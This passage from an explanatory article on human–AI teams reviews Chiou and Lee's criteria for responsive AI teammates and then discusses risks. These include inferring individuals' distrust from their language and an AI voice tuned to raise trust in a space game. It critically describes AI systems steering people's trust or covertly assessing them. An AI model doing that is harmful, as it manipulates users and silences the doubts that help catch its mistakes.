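| Prioritisation | Put the team's shared goals first when they conflict with its partner's | Report a gas leak to the commander although its partner wants to carry on |

The written warning in the pothole experiment partly met this standard, because its timing depended on what the person had just done. A more responsive drone would also change its own behaviour, perhaps by flying lower in the storm to get a clearer picture.

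Chiou and Lee also think an AI should tell people about its limits as they arise, instead of leaving them to the terms of use. Their criteria would change how researchers test AI teammates, because testing only whether an AI outperforms people at a task doesn't show how it handles different partners or requests it can't fulfil.

The criteria are at an early stage. Chiou and Lee's team used its own expertise to list 15 issues, which it grouped under the five headings. The team then searched the research literature, found 2,981 potentially relevant titles and reviewed the 315 most relevant in full. It reports substantial support for every criterion and no gaps, but the way it searched weakens this evidence. One search combined "adaptability" with "trust", and papers that discuss both will often conclude that adaptability matters. The team's next steps are to turn the criteria into a scoring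 guide and test it on people. Until somebody does that, we won't know whether teams work better when their AI scores well.

Critics say this approach is too abstract to test, and a theory that no result could contradict isn't much use to a designer. Chiou and Lee accept that this is a problem for a general view of trust as a relationship. But they reply that machines can be more or less responsive, so researchers can break responsivity down into items and rate them.

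That answers part of the criticism. Raters can check whether a robot warned its partner before its battery ran out. It is harder for them to judge whether a response was "useful" without looking at the outcome, and if they know that a mission succeeded, they will tend to give higher scores. The Ability criterion also covers hardware and access to information, so a well-equipped robot could score well on it without adapting to anyone. The criteria can also conflict, as when the commander and the rescuer want different things.

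A fair test would compare two robots with the same knowledge and skills, only one of which adapted to its partner. Das and colleagues' delivery-drone experiment came fairly close, and people did better with the adaptive assistant. But it tested only one small form of adaptation, in short scenes with a clear task, so it can't show whether responsivity sustains a team over months.

### The risks of monitoring and steering people

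A responsive AI has to observe people closely. Chiou and Lee's human-centred criterion includes a history of past interactions and familiarity with the person's personality and work style. They say a machine also needs privacy protections, but a rescuer's employer might also want access to a record detailed enough to predict when the rescuer will miss a warning.

Researchers can already estimate how much people trust others in general from what they write. *Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language* describes a model that learned from Facebook posts how trusting and distrusting people write. The researchers then applied it to about six million Twitter users to map trust across US counties. They wanted averages for whole areas, but anyone who applied such a model to named employees would be judging individuals.

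Judgements about who distrusts an AI would often be wrong. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees seriously distrusted its AI, a detector that classified 80% of each group correctly would flag 80 of them and 180 who didn't, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The distrustful employees might also be right about the AI. If people learned that sounding doubtful could count against them, they would stop voicing doubts, and the company would lose one of its best ways of finding out that the AI was making mistakes.

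Centeio Jorge warns that machines with the power to trust or distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy, and is particularly concerned about military uses. A robot that wrongly concludes a rescuer is unreliable may stop giving them difficult tasks, leaving them no chance to prove it wrong. Okamura and Yamada's participants could at least ignore the warning and press "Auto" again.

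An AI can also use what it learns about trust to influence people. In a space exploration game, Li tested whether features of a trusting human voice could help an AI teammate repair people's trust. Players invested more in the teammate over time when it had a "high-trusting" voice. A company that could measure trust after every sentence could test many voices and phrases and keep the ones that raised trust most, without improving the AI.

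People can resist this kind of influence more easily when they can see it. An inspector who reads "You've used the automatic inspection twice since the storm began, and it's now right only half the time" can check the weather and the indicator, or reply that there is a stranded driver to look after. If the drone just switched to a less confident voice, the inspector might change their behaviour without knowing that the software had assessed them.
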